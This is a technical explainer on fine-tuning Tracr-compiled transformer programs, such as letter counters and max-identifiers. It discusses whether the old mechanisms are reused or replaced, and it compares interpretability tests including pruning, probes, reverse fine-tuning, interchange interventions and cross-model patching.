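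### An earlier compiler that softened its programs

Researchers ran into the saturation problem in compiled networks well before Tracr. In *Adaptive Neural Compilation*, Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues (2016) wanted to use gradient descent to make a correct but slow program faster on a particular kind of data. They compiled programs into a small simulated computer with a memory, registers and a list of instructions. To make it trainable, they replaced every definite value with a probability distribution over possible values. For instance, at each step the computer carries out a mixture of instructions, weighted by probabilities from a softmax.

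An exactly compiled program gives the right instruction a probability of practically 1. Bunel and colleagues found that training could not move away from such a start because the softmax gradients were too small, so they started from a softened version in which the right choice was the most likely but others remained possible. In their program for finding the $k$-th element of a list, the right instruction started with a probability of 0.93 and the right registers for its inputs with 0.96. The gradients for the alternatives are then around forty orders of magnitude larger than in a default Tracr selector.

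Bunel and colleagues trained each of six programs from 100 random seeds and counted a run as successful if the result was correct on the test cases and faster than the original. The table gives the average number of steps each program took. The "ideal" column gives the number for the best program they could write for the same data.

| Task | Original | Best learned | Ideal | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
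| Read an array element | 6 | 4 | 4 | 37% |
| Add 1 to every element | 40 | 16 | 34 | 84% |
| Swap two elements | 10 | 6 | 6 | 27% |
| Find the $k$-th list element | 18 | 11 | 10 | 19% |
| Add two numbers | 20 | 9 | 6 | 12% |
| Sort an array | 38 | 18 | 9.5 | 74% |

Since each line of the program corresponds to one row of weights, the learned program was often readable from the weights. The original list program followed a chain of pointers, one element at a time. In the training data the elements were always next to each other in memory, so the learned version calculated the address directly, as $3 + 2k - 1$. It kept the steps that read the input and those that fetched and wrote the answer, and replaced the loop between them. Two of its instructions no longer contributed anything, but removing them would have required coordinated changes to several rows, which gradient descent rarely finds.

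The learned version of the program that adds 1 to every element beat the supposed ideal by writing to several memory cells at once, each with partial probability. No ordinary program can do that, so the learned version has no exact translation back into code. Softening a compiled program makes it trainable but also allows solutions that the original programming language can't express.

Bunel and colleagues' results show that gradient descent can rewrite parts of a compiled program if the starting point is soft enough. Success rates as low as 12% suggest that a softened program is still hard to improve. The results don't show that a compiled transformer will behave the same way on a new task, because they come from a computer that carries out explicit instructions and was trained to do its original job faster.

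### Compiled programs inside a language model

*Augmenting Language Models With Composable Differentiable Libraries* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2024) later used the same simulated computer as a component of a language model. It attached a library of compiled algorithms to the final layer of LLaMA 3.2, an open model from Meta. The language model had to read a request, choose an algorithm and supply its inputs. Saldyt and Kambhampati fine-tuned the language model's weights but kept the compiled algorithms frozen. Their experiments therefore test whether a training signal can pass through compiled code, but not whether the code itself would survive training.

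The training signal passed well through shallow algorithms. The one-billion-parameter version learned to use a compiled arithmetic table perfectly within nine passes through the training data. Sorting was much harder. The compiled sorting program often ran for hundreds of steps, and the training signal had to travel back through every one. Sorting accuracy was 36.5% on strings of 8 characters and 33.4% on strings of 12.

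Saldyt and Kambhampati conclude that trainability has limits as the number of steps grows, but their evidence is mixed. They blame much of the poor sorting on LLaMA's tokens, which can contain several characters, making the input hard to extract. In a cleaner test, they attached a program for Fibonacci numbers to a minimal network and varied its depth from 8 to 48 steps. Accuracy was 85.8% at 8 steps, 46.4% at 32 and 100% at 48, so it did not fall steadily with depth. Depth is less of a concern for Jain and colleagues' compiled models, which have only three blocks.

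### Does training preserve hand-built solutions?

A solution that training reaches by itself is probably fairly stable, because training would otherwise move past it. Training does reach some hand-built designs. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), an attention layer without softmax learned weights that closely matched the researchers' hand-built construction, even from a small set of training tasks. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) proves that an idealized form of gradient descent reaches a hand-built solution in a model with three attention heads. The proof assumes an initialization that sets the irrelevant blocks of weights to zero, which leaves few alternatives to learn. Neither attention mechanism uses softmax, so neither can saturate as Tracr's does.

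Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, is a less encouraging case. Chiang and Cholak built a two-layer transformer that does this for strings of any length, and it made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. When they trained ordinary transformers on the task, the models failed to learn it. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, attribute the difficulty to strong oscillations in the error when certain weights move slightly away from their correct values. Small weight changes can therefore introduce errors into a hand-built parity model that was exactly right.

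Lintilhac and Shaikh measured this kind of fragility in a hand-built transformer for functions that combine parities of up to five input bits. They used *sharpness*, which adds up how steeply the error curves upwards as the weights move in each direction. The hand-built model was roughly 100 times sharper than models that had learned the same functions, and its weights were about 100 times larger by their measure of overall size. Sharpness limits the learning rate, because in a direction where the error has curvature $\lambda$, gradient descent overshoots by more at every step once the learning rate exceeds $2/\lambda$. Learned models rarely resembled the hand-built one closely, which suggests that training tends to settle on flatter solutions of a different design.

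The same gap appears in logical reasoning. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) set weights by hand in BERT, an older Google language model, so that it solved simple logic problems of up to ten steps without error. They then trained BERT on sampled problems of up to six steps. It scored at least 95% on new problems generated the same way, but one version scored 57% on six-step problems generated by a different method, little better than guessing between true and false. It had learned statistical shortcuts, such as the fact that a statement is more likely to be provable if the problem contains more rules.

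In all these comparisons, training starts somewhere other than the hand-built solution, so they don't directly show what happens to a model that starts there. Saldyt and Kambhampati cite Zhang and colleagues as finding that gradient descent immediately leaves such a solution, but the training experiments just described use ordinary BERT, not the hand-built version.

Training should still change a compiled model's weights somewhat, even without a new task, because networks that choose among several answers usually train on cross-entropy, which penalizes low confidence as well as wrong answers. Without layer normalization, Chiang and Cholak's parity model is always right but barely confident on long strings, so its cross-entropy is close to that of random guessing. A Tracr counter for inputs of up to five letters gives the correct count a score of 1 and the other five counts a score of 0, which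 softmax converts into a probability of only 35% for the correct answer. Training on cross-entropy would therefore begin to change the counter's weights even if the task were still to count "a".

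## What can fine-tuning do to a compiled program, and how can the outcomes be told apart?

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes the compiled counter of "a"s until it reports the number of "b"s instead. Several different networks would give the same answers. If the researcher knows the original program, they can list in advance the networks likely to result and work out how each would behave when tested.

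### Four end states

The smallest change is a wrapper that adds a constant to the old count. For instance, training could change the last attention head so that it copies a count of 4 as 5. This is reuse with persistence. The answer is correct only if the "b"s outnumber the "a"s by exactly that constant.

Training could also edit the program in place. The first MLP layer would mark every "b" instead of every "a", and the later layers would select and count the marked letters as before. Whether this is reuse depends on how we define the old mechanism. The model reuses the steps that count marked letters, but it replaces the test for "a" and no longer computes the number of "a"s anywhere.

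Alternatively, the model could build a new path and leave the old one running but unused (replacement with persistence). For example, if every input has the same length, the idle attention head in Block 0 could compute an average proportional to the number of "b"s, and a later layer could convert it into a count. The old counter would still count "a"s without affecting the answer.

Finally, training could overwrite the program, an outcome called replacement without persistence. The old weights would then implement the new computation, and the count of "a"s would disappear. A fine-tuned model may also combine several of these changes, for instance by weighing a shifted old count against a new one.

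### The planted correlation

In random strings, the number of "a"s is a poor guide to the number of "b"s, so a wrapper has little to gain. Jain and colleagues gave it something to gain by planting a spurious correlation in the fine-tuning data. If $r(x, \text{a})$ is the number of "a"s in the string $x$, the correlated strings satisfy

$$r(x, \text{b}) - r(x, \text{a}) = q,$$

where $q$ is a constant.

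When $q = 1$, a wrapper that adds 1 to the number of "a"s and a true counter of "b"s both output 5 for a string with 4 "a"s and 5 "b"s. If the string has 9 "b"s instead, the wrapper still outputs 5, while the true counter outputs 9. The 46-letter sample string that Jain and colleagues print has six "a"s and ten "b"s, so the wrapper would output 7 instead of 10.

$C_{Tr}$ is the share of fine-tuning examples that contain the correlation, and $C_{Te}$ is the share of test examples that do. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the compiled models with $C_{Tr}$ at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. They used four learning rates for each value, which gave 28 fine-tuned versions of each program. They tested every version on one set of strings with $C_{Te} = 1$ and another with $C_{Te} = 0$.

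When $C_{Tr}$ is 1, the wrapper fits the data as well as true counting does. When it is 0.9, the wrapper is wrong on one example in ten. The model can't restrict the wrapper to the examples it gets right, because recognizing those examples would require counting the "b"s.

The experiment on the max-identifier, which is compiled to find the fifth-largest letter, has a similar design. Fine-tuning trains the model to find the letter at another rank, and the planted correlation keeps the new answer a fixed distance from the old one in the alphabet. In one set of runs, the new target was the seventh-largest letter, which the correlation placed three letters after the fifth-largest. A wrapper could produce the new answer by shifting the old one three letters forward. On the sample input b, d, a, f, h, m, x, p, q, n, which lacks the correlation, it would turn "h" into "k", but the seventh-largest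 letter is "n".

An edit in place would only have to change which letter the model marks, from the one with four others ahead of it to the one with six, because the model already ranks all the letters. It would reuse nearly the whole program and be right on every input.

### Capability and relevance

Jain and colleagues state their conclusions in terms of *capabilities*, which they define formally. They divide an input $x$ into a part that identifies the task and a part $x_d$ that contains the data. A model $M$ with $L$ layers possesses a capability if, for every input in the task's domain, there is a layer $l \le L$ for which

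$$\mathrm{Read}_l(M(x)) = f(x_d).$$

Here $f$ gives the correct result and $\mathrm{Read}_l$ is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the values at layer $l$. The domain matters because most abilities have limits. For example, an 8-bit adder can add, even though it overflows on larger numbers.

This definition only requires that someone could read the old result somewhere inside the model, so it covers whether the result persists, not whether the model reuses it. By this definition, a fine-tuned counter that still contains a count of "a"s but doesn't use it has the old capability. The conclusion that fine-tuning rarely alters capabilities is therefore compatible with a model having replaced the old mechanism for its new task.

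*Relevance* describes how useful an old capability is for the new task. Suppose fine-tuning can turn the old function $f$ into $g \circ f$, which gets every fine-tuning example right. The capability is *strongly relevant* if $g \circ f$ is also right on the task in general, and *weakly relevant* if it is right only on the fine-tuning data. In an example from Jain and colleagues, the task is to continue a passage in keeping with its story. Recognizing sentiment is strongly relevant, while spotting negative words is weakly relevant, because "definitely not bad" contains negative words but is praise.

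Counting "a"s is weakly relevant to counting "b"s when the correlation is present. Strictly, the definition applies only when $C_{Tr} = 1$, since otherwise the wrapper gets some of the fine-tuning examples wrong. Relevance also depends on which part of a program one considers. The max-identifier's ranking of all the letters is strongly relevant to finding the seventh-largest letter because the ranking determines it. The program's final answer, the fifth-largest letter, is not strongly relevant because it doesn't determine the seventh-largest.

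### Accuracy on both tasks

The compiled counter receives only a string, and nothing indicates which letter to count. Jain and colleagues compare its one answer with both the number of "a"s and the number of "b"s. When these numbers differ, the answer can match at most one of them. A model that has learned to count "b"s must therefore fail at counting "a"s whether or not the old program remains, so its failure is not evidence that the program is gone.

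Accuracy on the new task is more informative. A pure wrapper gets every string right when $C_{Te} = 1$ and every string wrong when $C_{Te} = 0$. If the wrong answers are always one more than the number of "a"s, they clearly depend on that number, although a newly learned counter of "a"s would produce the same pattern. The other three end states all count "b"s correctly, so accuracy can't separate them.

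Low scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. In 46-letter strings drawn uniformly from nine letters, a model that always answered 5 would be right about 19% of the time.

Even a perfect score can mislead if the test covers only a sample of inputs. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, examined a learned counting program that scored 100% on sampled strings but failed on another string of a permitted length. It had counted correctly, but its output labels didn't include the number it needed. After they added examples with larger counts and retrained the models, the new versions passed a test on every possible input. Testing every input would be easy for a compiled counter of five-letter strings, which has only 59,049 full-length inputs, but not for one of 46-letter strings.

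### Attention maps

An attention map shows how much each position attends to every other. In the compiled counter, the second position in Block 1 originally attends to the "a"s. If it attends to the "b"s after fine-tuning, fine-tuning has probably edited the program in place. In the max-identifier, the map of Block 0 shows the ranking and the map of Block 2 shows which letter the model reads out, so a researcher can see whether the ranking or the readout changed without the other.

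If the second position still attends to the "a"s, the old selector persists, but the model may not use the resulting count. Jain and colleagues say that attention indicates a token's influence only "in a crude sense".

Attention to both letters is even harder to interpret. If the second position attended equally to BOS, 4 "a"s and 9 "b"s, BOS would receive 1/14 of the attention, which the next layer would convert into a count of 13. A model that attends to both letters and still outputs 9 must be separating them in a way the attention map doesn't show, for example by fetching different values from each.

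### Pruning

Pruning means setting selected weights to zero. Jain and colleagues used it to look for wrappers, on the reasoning that if a wrapper hides the old count, removing the wrapper should bring the count back. To choose the weights, they calculated the gradient of the error $L$ on the *old* task and multiplied it by each weight $\theta_i$. Setting a weight to zero changes the error by approximately

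$$L(\theta_i = 0) - L(\theta) \approx -\theta_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i},$$

so the weights with the largest products are those whose removal should help the old task most. Jain and colleagues removed individual weights from compiled models and whole neurons from models trained on data.

If removing a few weights makes the model count "a"s again, the old count must have persisted, and a small part of the network must have been keeping it out of the answer. That part could be a wrapper, but it could also be a new path whose stronger signal outweighs the old count at the output. Removing either one would restore the old answer and destroy the new one, so pruning can show that the old count persisted without showing that the fine-tuned model reuses it.

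The method can also miss important weights, because the approximation holds only for small changes and setting a large weight to zero is a large change. In saturated attention, for example, the product is tiny even for a weight whose removal would completely change where a head attends.

Jain and colleagues checked whether a pruned model might score better merely by giving the same common answer every time. They plotted the answers and found that the pruned models still gave a range of counts.

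### Linear probes

A linear probe is a single linear layer trained to predict a quantity from a model's internal values. Jain and colleagues trained one probe on the residual stream after each block, for 4,000 steps, to test whether it could recover the number of "a"s. They describe this procedure for the models trained on data, reading the stream at the token before the answer. For a compiled counter, the probe would have to read the second position.

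A successful probe fits the formal definition of a capability almost exactly, so it too is evidence that the capability persists, not that the model reuses it. On correlated strings, a probe could also succeed for the wrong reason, by reading the number of "b"s and subtracting 1 to get the number of "a"s. The test strings must therefore not contain the correlation, so Jain and colleagues set $C_{Te}$ to 0.

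Even then, the probe might find a count that the old program didn't produce. A head that averages all the letters of a fixed-length input makes the count of each letter available to a linear readout, even if training has overwritten the old counter. In a compiled model, the researcher can avoid this problem by directly reading the dimensions that originally held the count.

### Reverse fine-tuning

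In reverse fine-tuning, or reFT, the researcher trains the fine-tuned model on its original task again and measures how quickly the old ability returns. Jain and colleagues argue that if the ability returns within a few steps, fine-tuning didn't meaningfully alter it. They made the test harder by using a lower learning rate than in the original fine-tuning.

The speed needs to be compared with a baseline, since any network that can count one letter might quickly learn to count another. The baseline was a model that learned to count "b"s from the start and then learned to count "a"s. If the reverse fine-tuned model learns faster than the baseline, it must have kept something from when it first counted "a"s.

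For a compiled counter, the closest equivalent baseline is a model compiled to count "b"s. Editing the old program in place produces almost the same network, so the edited model should relearn "a"s about as fast as the baseline, even though it has kept most of its original weights. Models with a wrapper or an idle counter should both relearn faster than the baseline, and reverse fine-tuning can't tell these two cases apart or locate what remains of the old program.

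### Interchange interventions

An *interchange intervention*, unlike the five tests above, changes the old count to see whether the new answer changes with it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines it as running a model on one input, the *base*, while fixing some internal variables to the values they would have on another input, the *source*.

Suppose the base has 4 "a"s and 9 "b"s, and the source has 7 "a"s and 3 "b"s. The researcher runs the fine-tuned counter on the source, records the count dimensions at the second position after Block 1, and then runs the model on the base with the recorded values in place of its own. A model with a wrapper should output 8, the source's 7 "a"s plus 1. A model whose program fine-tuning has edited in place should output 3, the number of "b"s in the source. A model with an idle old counter should still output 9.

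The swap must happen before Block 2 copies the count, or it can't affect the answer. The strings must also lack the planted correlation. If the base had 4 "a"s and 5 "b"s and the source had 7 "a"s and 8 "b"s, the wrapper and the edited program would both output 8.

A single pair of strings could give the expected answer by chance, so researchers test many pairs. They make the same swap in the network and in an abstract program they think describes it. *PLOT* (2026) defines *interchange intervention accuracy* as the fraction of pairs for which the two outputs agree. For the counter, one could write a program for each end state and see which best predicts the network's outputs after the swaps.

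Fine-tuning may have moved the count out of its original dimensions. Swapping those dimensions would then wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use the count. *Causal Abstraction* also describes a *distributed* version of the swap for values spread over several dimensions. It converts the stream to new coordinates, makes the swap there and converts the result back.

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) tested how much the choice of directions matters in Tracr models. Lžičař compiled two programs that mark each "b" following an "a" and agree on all 30 two-letter-alphabet strings of up to four letters. At four intermediate steps, the two directions the compiler had assigned explained the effect of removing them almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because they were the directions removed. The other named pairs did badly, with relative errors of at least 0.67. However, the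 best of 500 random pairs had errors of 0.009 to 0.058, and at the final output every random pair did as well as the compiler's. An intervention on the counter should therefore target an intermediate value and use random directions as a control.

Swapping one value at a time can also miss a mechanism that works together with another. Suppose a fine-tuned counter computes both the old count plus 1 and a new count of "b"s, and outputs the larger. On the base string these are 5 and 9, so it outputs 9. Changing the old count to 7 raises the first number to 8, but the output is still 9, so the old counter appears unused even though its result is still part of the comparison.

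Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, study this problem and propose a test that also changes both values at once. If $y(u, v)$ is the output when the two values are $u$ and $v$, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the original and replacement values, the test calculates

$$[\,y(u_1, v_1) - y(u_1, v_0)\,] - [\,y(u_0, v_1) - y(u_0, v_0)\,].$$

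The result is zero if changing $v$ has the same effect whatever $u$ is. In the example, $u$ is the old count, which we replace with 7, and $v$ is the new count, which we replace with 3. The formula gives (8 − 9) − (5 − 9) = 3, so the two counts interact.

Kadu and colleagues measured such interactions in three language models. In 171 of 185 runs, changing two components together made the interaction predicted from their connection more than ten times as visible, in mean square. Interactions can still be small. In a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, changing an earlier attention head altered the effect of a later one by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size.

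### Cross-model activation patching

In *cross-model activation patching*, which Prakash and colleagues introduced in their study of objects in boxes, the researcher runs two models on the same input and copies the values of a component from one model to the same component in the other. Interchange interventions instead use one model and two inputs. According to *Weight Patching* (2026), cross-model patching identifies where information relevant to the behaviour becomes causally effective.

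For the counter, a researcher could run both models on a string with 4 "a"s and 9 "b"s and copy the count from the fine-tuned model into the original. If fine-tuning edited the program in place, the original would now answer 9. If fine-tuning added a wrapper or a new path, the original would still answer 4, because the old count is the same in both models. Cross-model patching can therefore find what fine-tuning changed, but showing whether the answer depends on a value that stayed the same requires an interchange intervention.

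Repeating the experiment after each block shows where fine-tuning changed the model. If it changed the letter test, copying the entire residual stream from the fine-tuned model into the original after Block 0 is enough to make the original count "b"s. If it added a wrapper in Block 2, copying the stream has no effect until after that block.

*Representational Inertia* (2026) patches in the opposite direction, putting the base model's activations into fine-tuned language models to see whether the models return to their old behaviour. Patching after Block 1 would not restore the old behaviour of a counter with a wrapper in Block 2, because the wrapper would still add 1 to the count.

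Patching between models assumes that both represent information in the same way. Prakash and colleagues note that their models could have used entirely different subspaces, but the patches worked. Two versions of a compiled counter start with identical dimensions, but patching the wrong ones can still hide an effect. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), moving one selected subspace from a fine-tuned model into its base model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Moving a few directions in which the two models differed raised it to 73.0%. A failed patch is therefore weak evidence until the researcher has also patched the whole residual stream.

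### Comparing whole interpretations

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* presents a method for deciding whether two networks work the same way, without first having to explain either one. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Its algorithm, Congruity, approximates this test by comparing variants of the two networks.

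The algorithm first makes a variant of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour. It then checks whether each network's internal values are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of the other network. Closeness here means how well a linear transformation can turn one set of values into the other. If $s$ is the number of times a network is at least as close to its own variant, over $n$ rounds with two comparisons each, the score is

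$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If two networks have the same interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant in about half the comparisons, so $s/n$ and the score are both near 1. If the interpretations differ, each network is always closer to its own variant, so $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva, who developed the method, calibrated it on six programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting the numbers and two by looking for duplicates. They compiled each program with Tracr and trained 100 variants that were more realistic than the compiled network, all at least 96% accurate. Scores were high for networks with the same program. They averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the two groups, so the score also reflects broad similarities between programs.

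The algorithm assumes that both networks do the same task and give similar outputs, so it can't directly compare a counter of "a"s with its fine-tuned successor. A researcher could instead compare the successor with a model compiled to count "b"s. A high score would suggest that the successor uses the same method as the compiled model, but the algorithm wouldn't identify that method. The comparison would also be a poor test of whether the original counter survives fine-tuning, because an idle counter of "a"s doesn't affect behaviour and the algorithm may therefore alter it.

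### Expected results

The table lists the expected results for each end state in its pure form, assuming that any surviving count of "a"s stays in its original dimensions. These results are inferences from the program, not measurements. The rows on swapping and patching use the strings described above, and the baseline for reverse fine-tuning is a model compiled to count "b"s.

| | Wrapper | Edit in place | New path, old one idle | Overwritten program |
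|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | reuse with persistence | reuse of the counting steps, replacement of the letter test | replacement with persistence | replacement without persistence |
| Accuracy on "b"s, $C_{Te} = 1$ | high | high | high | high |
| Accuracy on "b"s, $C_{Te} = 0$ | zero | high | high | high |
| Attention from the second position in Block 1 | to "a"s | to "b"s | to "a"s | no fixed pattern |
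| Pruning restores the count of "a"s | yes | no | only if the old count still reaches the output | no |
| Count of "a"s readable in its old dimensions | yes | no | yes | no |
| Speed of reverse fine-tuning | faster than baseline | similar to baseline | faster than baseline | no faster than baseline |
| Answer after swapping the count between inputs | 8 | 3 | 9 | 9, or unpredictable if the dimensions have a new use |
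| Original model's answer with the fine-tuned model's count | 4 | 9 | 4 | unpredictable |
| Congruity with a compiled counter of "b"s | low on correlated strings | high | depends on the new path | depends on the new program |

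## What happened when compiled counters and sorters were fine-tuned?

Jain and colleagues released these early experiments in November 2023, ten months after Tracr appeared. They measured the accuracy of the fine-tuned counters, looked at their attention maps, pruned them, and trained them to count "a"s again. For the max-identifiers, they report only accuracy and maps of the attention and MLP layers. Because they report no linear probes or interchange interventions on compiled models, their results don't directly show whether a new answer depends on an old value. Any verdict on reuse has to combine weaker tests with knowledge of the program.

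### How well the counters learned to count "b"s

The table gives the percent accuracy of each of the 28 fine-tuned counters at counting "b"s. The columns are learning rates. In each cell, the first number is for test strings with the planted correlation ($C_{Te} = 1$) and the second for strings without it ($C_{Te} = 0$).

| $C_{Tr}$ | $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
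| 0 | 100 / 100 | 96.3 / 98.8 | 1.2 / 27.2 | 0.0 / 28.7 |
| 0.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99.2 | 15.0 / 24.3 | 0.1 / 24.4 |
| 0.5 | 100 / 100 | 99.4 / 95.9 | 90.9 / 2.3 | 65.1 / 5.6 |
| 0.6 | 100 / 100 | 99.9 / 98.8 | 94.2 / 2.2 | 70.3 / 4.8 |
| 0.8 | 100 / 100 | 99.6 / 97.0 | 98.3 / 0.7 | 84.2 / 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 100 / 100 | 98.5 / 39.3 | 97.8 / 0.7 | 98.3 / 0.7 |
| 1 | 100 / 0.7 | 98.3 / 0.2 | 94.3 / 2.2 | 98.3 / 0.2 |

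Eleven of the 28 counters learned the new task in general, with at least 95% accuracy on both kinds of string. Nine learned only the shortcut, scoring above 90% on correlated strings and below 3% on the others. The remaining eight either failed or fell in between.

Small differences in the table mean little, because Jain and colleagues give one figure for each setting and don't report how much repeated runs vary. One row may also contain a copying error, because the accuracies on both letters and both test sets at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and $C_{Tr} = 0.9$ are identical to those at $10^{-3}$ and $C_{Tr} = 0.8$.

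### Fine-tuning without the correlation

When $C_{Tr}$ is 0, a wrapper has nothing to gain. What the counter did instead depended on the learning rate.

At $10^{-2}$ it learned to count "b"s with 98.8% accuracy on uncorrelated strings, and the second position in Block 1 attended to both letters. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model gained a new ability while the old one was probably still present. They also mapped the output of the MLP layer in Block 1, where neurons corresponding to "a" were still active but in a different output channel.

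Attention to both letters doesn't show how the model separates them, because two different designs could produce the same attention map. The string in the published map has three "a"s and five "b"s. If each of these letters and BOS received one ninth of the attention, the original counting layer would output 8. The model could then count the "a"s and subtract them to get 5, which would reuse the old selection of "a"s. It could instead divide the attention on the "b"s by the attention on BOS (5/9 ÷ 1/9 = 5), in which case the attention to "a"s would be a leftover with no effect on the answer.

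The evidence at $10^{-2}$ suggests that the old selector persists, but it doesn't show whether the new answer uses it. It is also unclear whether the old count persists, because activity that has moved to another channel may no longer represent that count.

At $10^{-1}$ the counter scored 100% on both kinds of string, and its attention map no longer resembled the compiled one. Jain and colleagues conclude that training distorted the old ability and the model learned a different one. This looks like an overwritten program, or replacement without persistence. But some of the program could still have survived, since an attention map of Block 1 doesn't show whether Block 0 still marks the "a"s.

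At learning rates of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-4}$, the counter failed to learn the new task. Its accuracy was 27% to 29%, not far above the 19% a constant answer would get on random 46-letter strings. Its attention stayed on the "a"s, and Jain and colleagues present this as evidence that fine-tuning at a small learning rate leaves the old ability in place. But we can't infer how models adapt to a new task from a counter that hadn't learned it.

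These runs also damaged the old program. After training at $10^{-3}$, the model's answer matched the number of "a"s on only 25.7% of uncorrelated strings, whereas the original program always gives the right number. Training disrupted the output without redirecting the attention head. This outcome is neither reuse nor replacement, because the model did not produce a correct new answer that either could explain.

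### Fine-tuning with the correlation

When every fine-tuning string contained the correlation, the counters learned to exploit it at all four learning rates. At a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, accuracy was 98.3% on strings with the correlation and 0.2% on strings without it. The second position still attended to the "a"s and gave almost no attention to the "b"s. Both results suggest a wrapper, and therefore reuse with persistence.

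Attention is a less reliable guide when only some of the strings contain the correlation. In the runs at $10^{-2}$, attention to the "b"s weakened as $C_{Tr}$ rose, but accuracy on uncorrelated strings stayed above 95% up to $C_{Tr} = 0.8$, then fell to 39.3% at 0.9. A counter can evidently count "b"s well while attending to them weakly.

Even at $C_{Tr} = 0.9$, a wrapper would have been wrong on about 96,000 of the 960,000 strings in a run. Those strings were enough for the model to learn to count perfectly at a learning rate of $10^{-1}$, but not at $10^{-2}$.

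The effect of the learning rate is clearest at $C_{Tr} = 0.5$, where a wrapper is wrong on half of the fine-tuning examples. At a rate of $10^{-2}$, the counter learned to count "b"s, with 95.9% accuracy on uncorrelated strings. At $10^{-3}$, it learned the shortcut, scoring 90.9% on correlated strings and 2.3% on the rest. The data were of the same kind in both cases, so the learning rate must have made the difference. The model probably could not learn true counting at $10^{-3}$, as the runs without the correlation suggest, so the best it could do was to be right half the time.

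This weakens Jain and colleagues' conclusion that a model with a relevant old ability tends to learn a minimal transformation of it. The compiled counters did this, but partly because they had no other way to improve at low learning rates.

The counter fine-tuned at $10^{-1}$ with $C_{Tr} = 1$ gave the unaltered number of "a"s on 35.8% of uncorrelated strings and on none of the correlated ones. A simple wrapper that always adds the same constant to the number of "a"s can't produce this pattern. Either the model adds the constant only to some counts, or its answer also depends on something else in the string. The attention map still shows the "a"s, so the old selector seems to persist, but it is unclear what the model does with the result.

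### Removing a single weight

Pruning provides the best evidence for wrappers. Jain and colleagues removed individual weights that their gradient method identified as harmful to counting "a"s. In counters fine-tuned on correlated data, removing one weight could raise accuracy at counting "a"s by over 60%. This must mean percentage points, because accuracy on uncorrelated strings with $C_{Tr} = 1$ before pruning was only 4.2% at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$ and 10.3% at $10^{-3}$.

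Counters fine-tuned without the correlation showed no such gain. They serve as a control, because if the method could create a counter of "a"s by searching through enough weights, it should have succeeded there too. Pruning also revealed no wrapper in the counters trained at $10^{-1}$, even with the correlation. Removing up to 20 weights or neurons gave results consistent with the single-weight tests.

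The location of the weights is more surprising, because a wrapper in the strict sense, $g \circ f$, would come after the count. In their plots, Jain and colleagues label two of the weights "B1WV97-0" and "B1WK148-1". These labels appear to refer to the value and key matrices of the attention head in Block 1, which affect what information the head copies and which positions it copies from. If so, the changes are inside the head that counts the "a"s.

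A calculation from the compiled program shows that a small change inside this head could have the same effect as a wrapper. The head normally fetches a value of 1 from BOS, so three "a"s produce 1/4, which the MLP layer then matches to a count. Suppose training lowered the fetched value to 0.85. Three "a"s would then produce 0.85/4 = 0.2125, which is closer to 1/5 than to 1/4, so the layer would output 4. If the boundaries between counts lie halfway between the expected values, this one change adds 1 to every count from 2 to 7. If a separate new weight caused the change, removing it would restore the original count.

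Jain and colleagues don't explain what the two weights do, so this is only one possibility. If it is right, the new answer would still depend on the old selection of "a"s, which is reuse, but the correct number of "a"s would no longer exist anywhere in the model. Reading the dimensions that originally held the count would show whether this had happened.

### Training the counters to count "a"s again

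Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the counters to count "a"s again. Counters that had been fine-tuned on "b"s at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$ recovered their old attention to "a"s even at $10^{-4}$, a rate too low for the compiled counter to learn "b"s. Counters that had been fine-tuned at $10^{-1}$ did not recover it even at $10^{-3}$, which fits the other evidence that the highest rate overwrote the program.

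The baseline model, which had counted "b"s from the start, learned to count "a"s only at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, and it took longer than the reverse fine-tuned counter. The reverse fine-tuned counter had once counted "a"s, so it had probably kept something useful. At around 1,000 steps, this counter did worse at $10^{-2}$ than at $10^{-3}$. Jain and colleagues attribute this to a learning rate so high that the model essentially had to retrain.

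The baseline may also have been harder to train. If it was freshly compiled, its attention would have been as saturated as that of the original counter, which also failed to learn a new letter at low learning rates. The reverse fine-tuned model had already been trained for 10,000 steps, which could have made its attention easier to change. In that case, part of its advantage would come from having been trained at all, rather than from a retained ability to count "a"s.

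The detailed accuracies for reverse fine-tuning are hard to use because the column headings in the published table can't be right. Taken literally, they mean that one model gave the number of "a"s on 96.5% of correlated strings and the number of "b"s on 100% of the same strings, although the two counts always differ. The figures make sense if each pair instead gives one accuracy at an earlier and a later point in training, as in the tables for data-trained models. On this reading, the accuracies for the two letters don't add up to more than 100% in any of the 28 rows.

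If this reading is correct, the old ability did not always return. With reverse fine-tuning at $10^{-4}$, final accuracy at counting "a"s on both test sets was at least 96.8% when $C_{Tr}$ was 0 or 1, but below 30% when it was 0.2, 0.5 or 0.6. Jain and colleagues don't discuss this gap.

### The max-identifier

The max-identifier starts closer to its new task because it already ranks all the letters. The table gives its accuracy on the new task in the same format, with correlated strings first.

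| $C_{Tr}$ | $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.5 / 99.3 | 0.2 / 52.6 | 20.2 / 28.5 | 82.6 / 91.1 |
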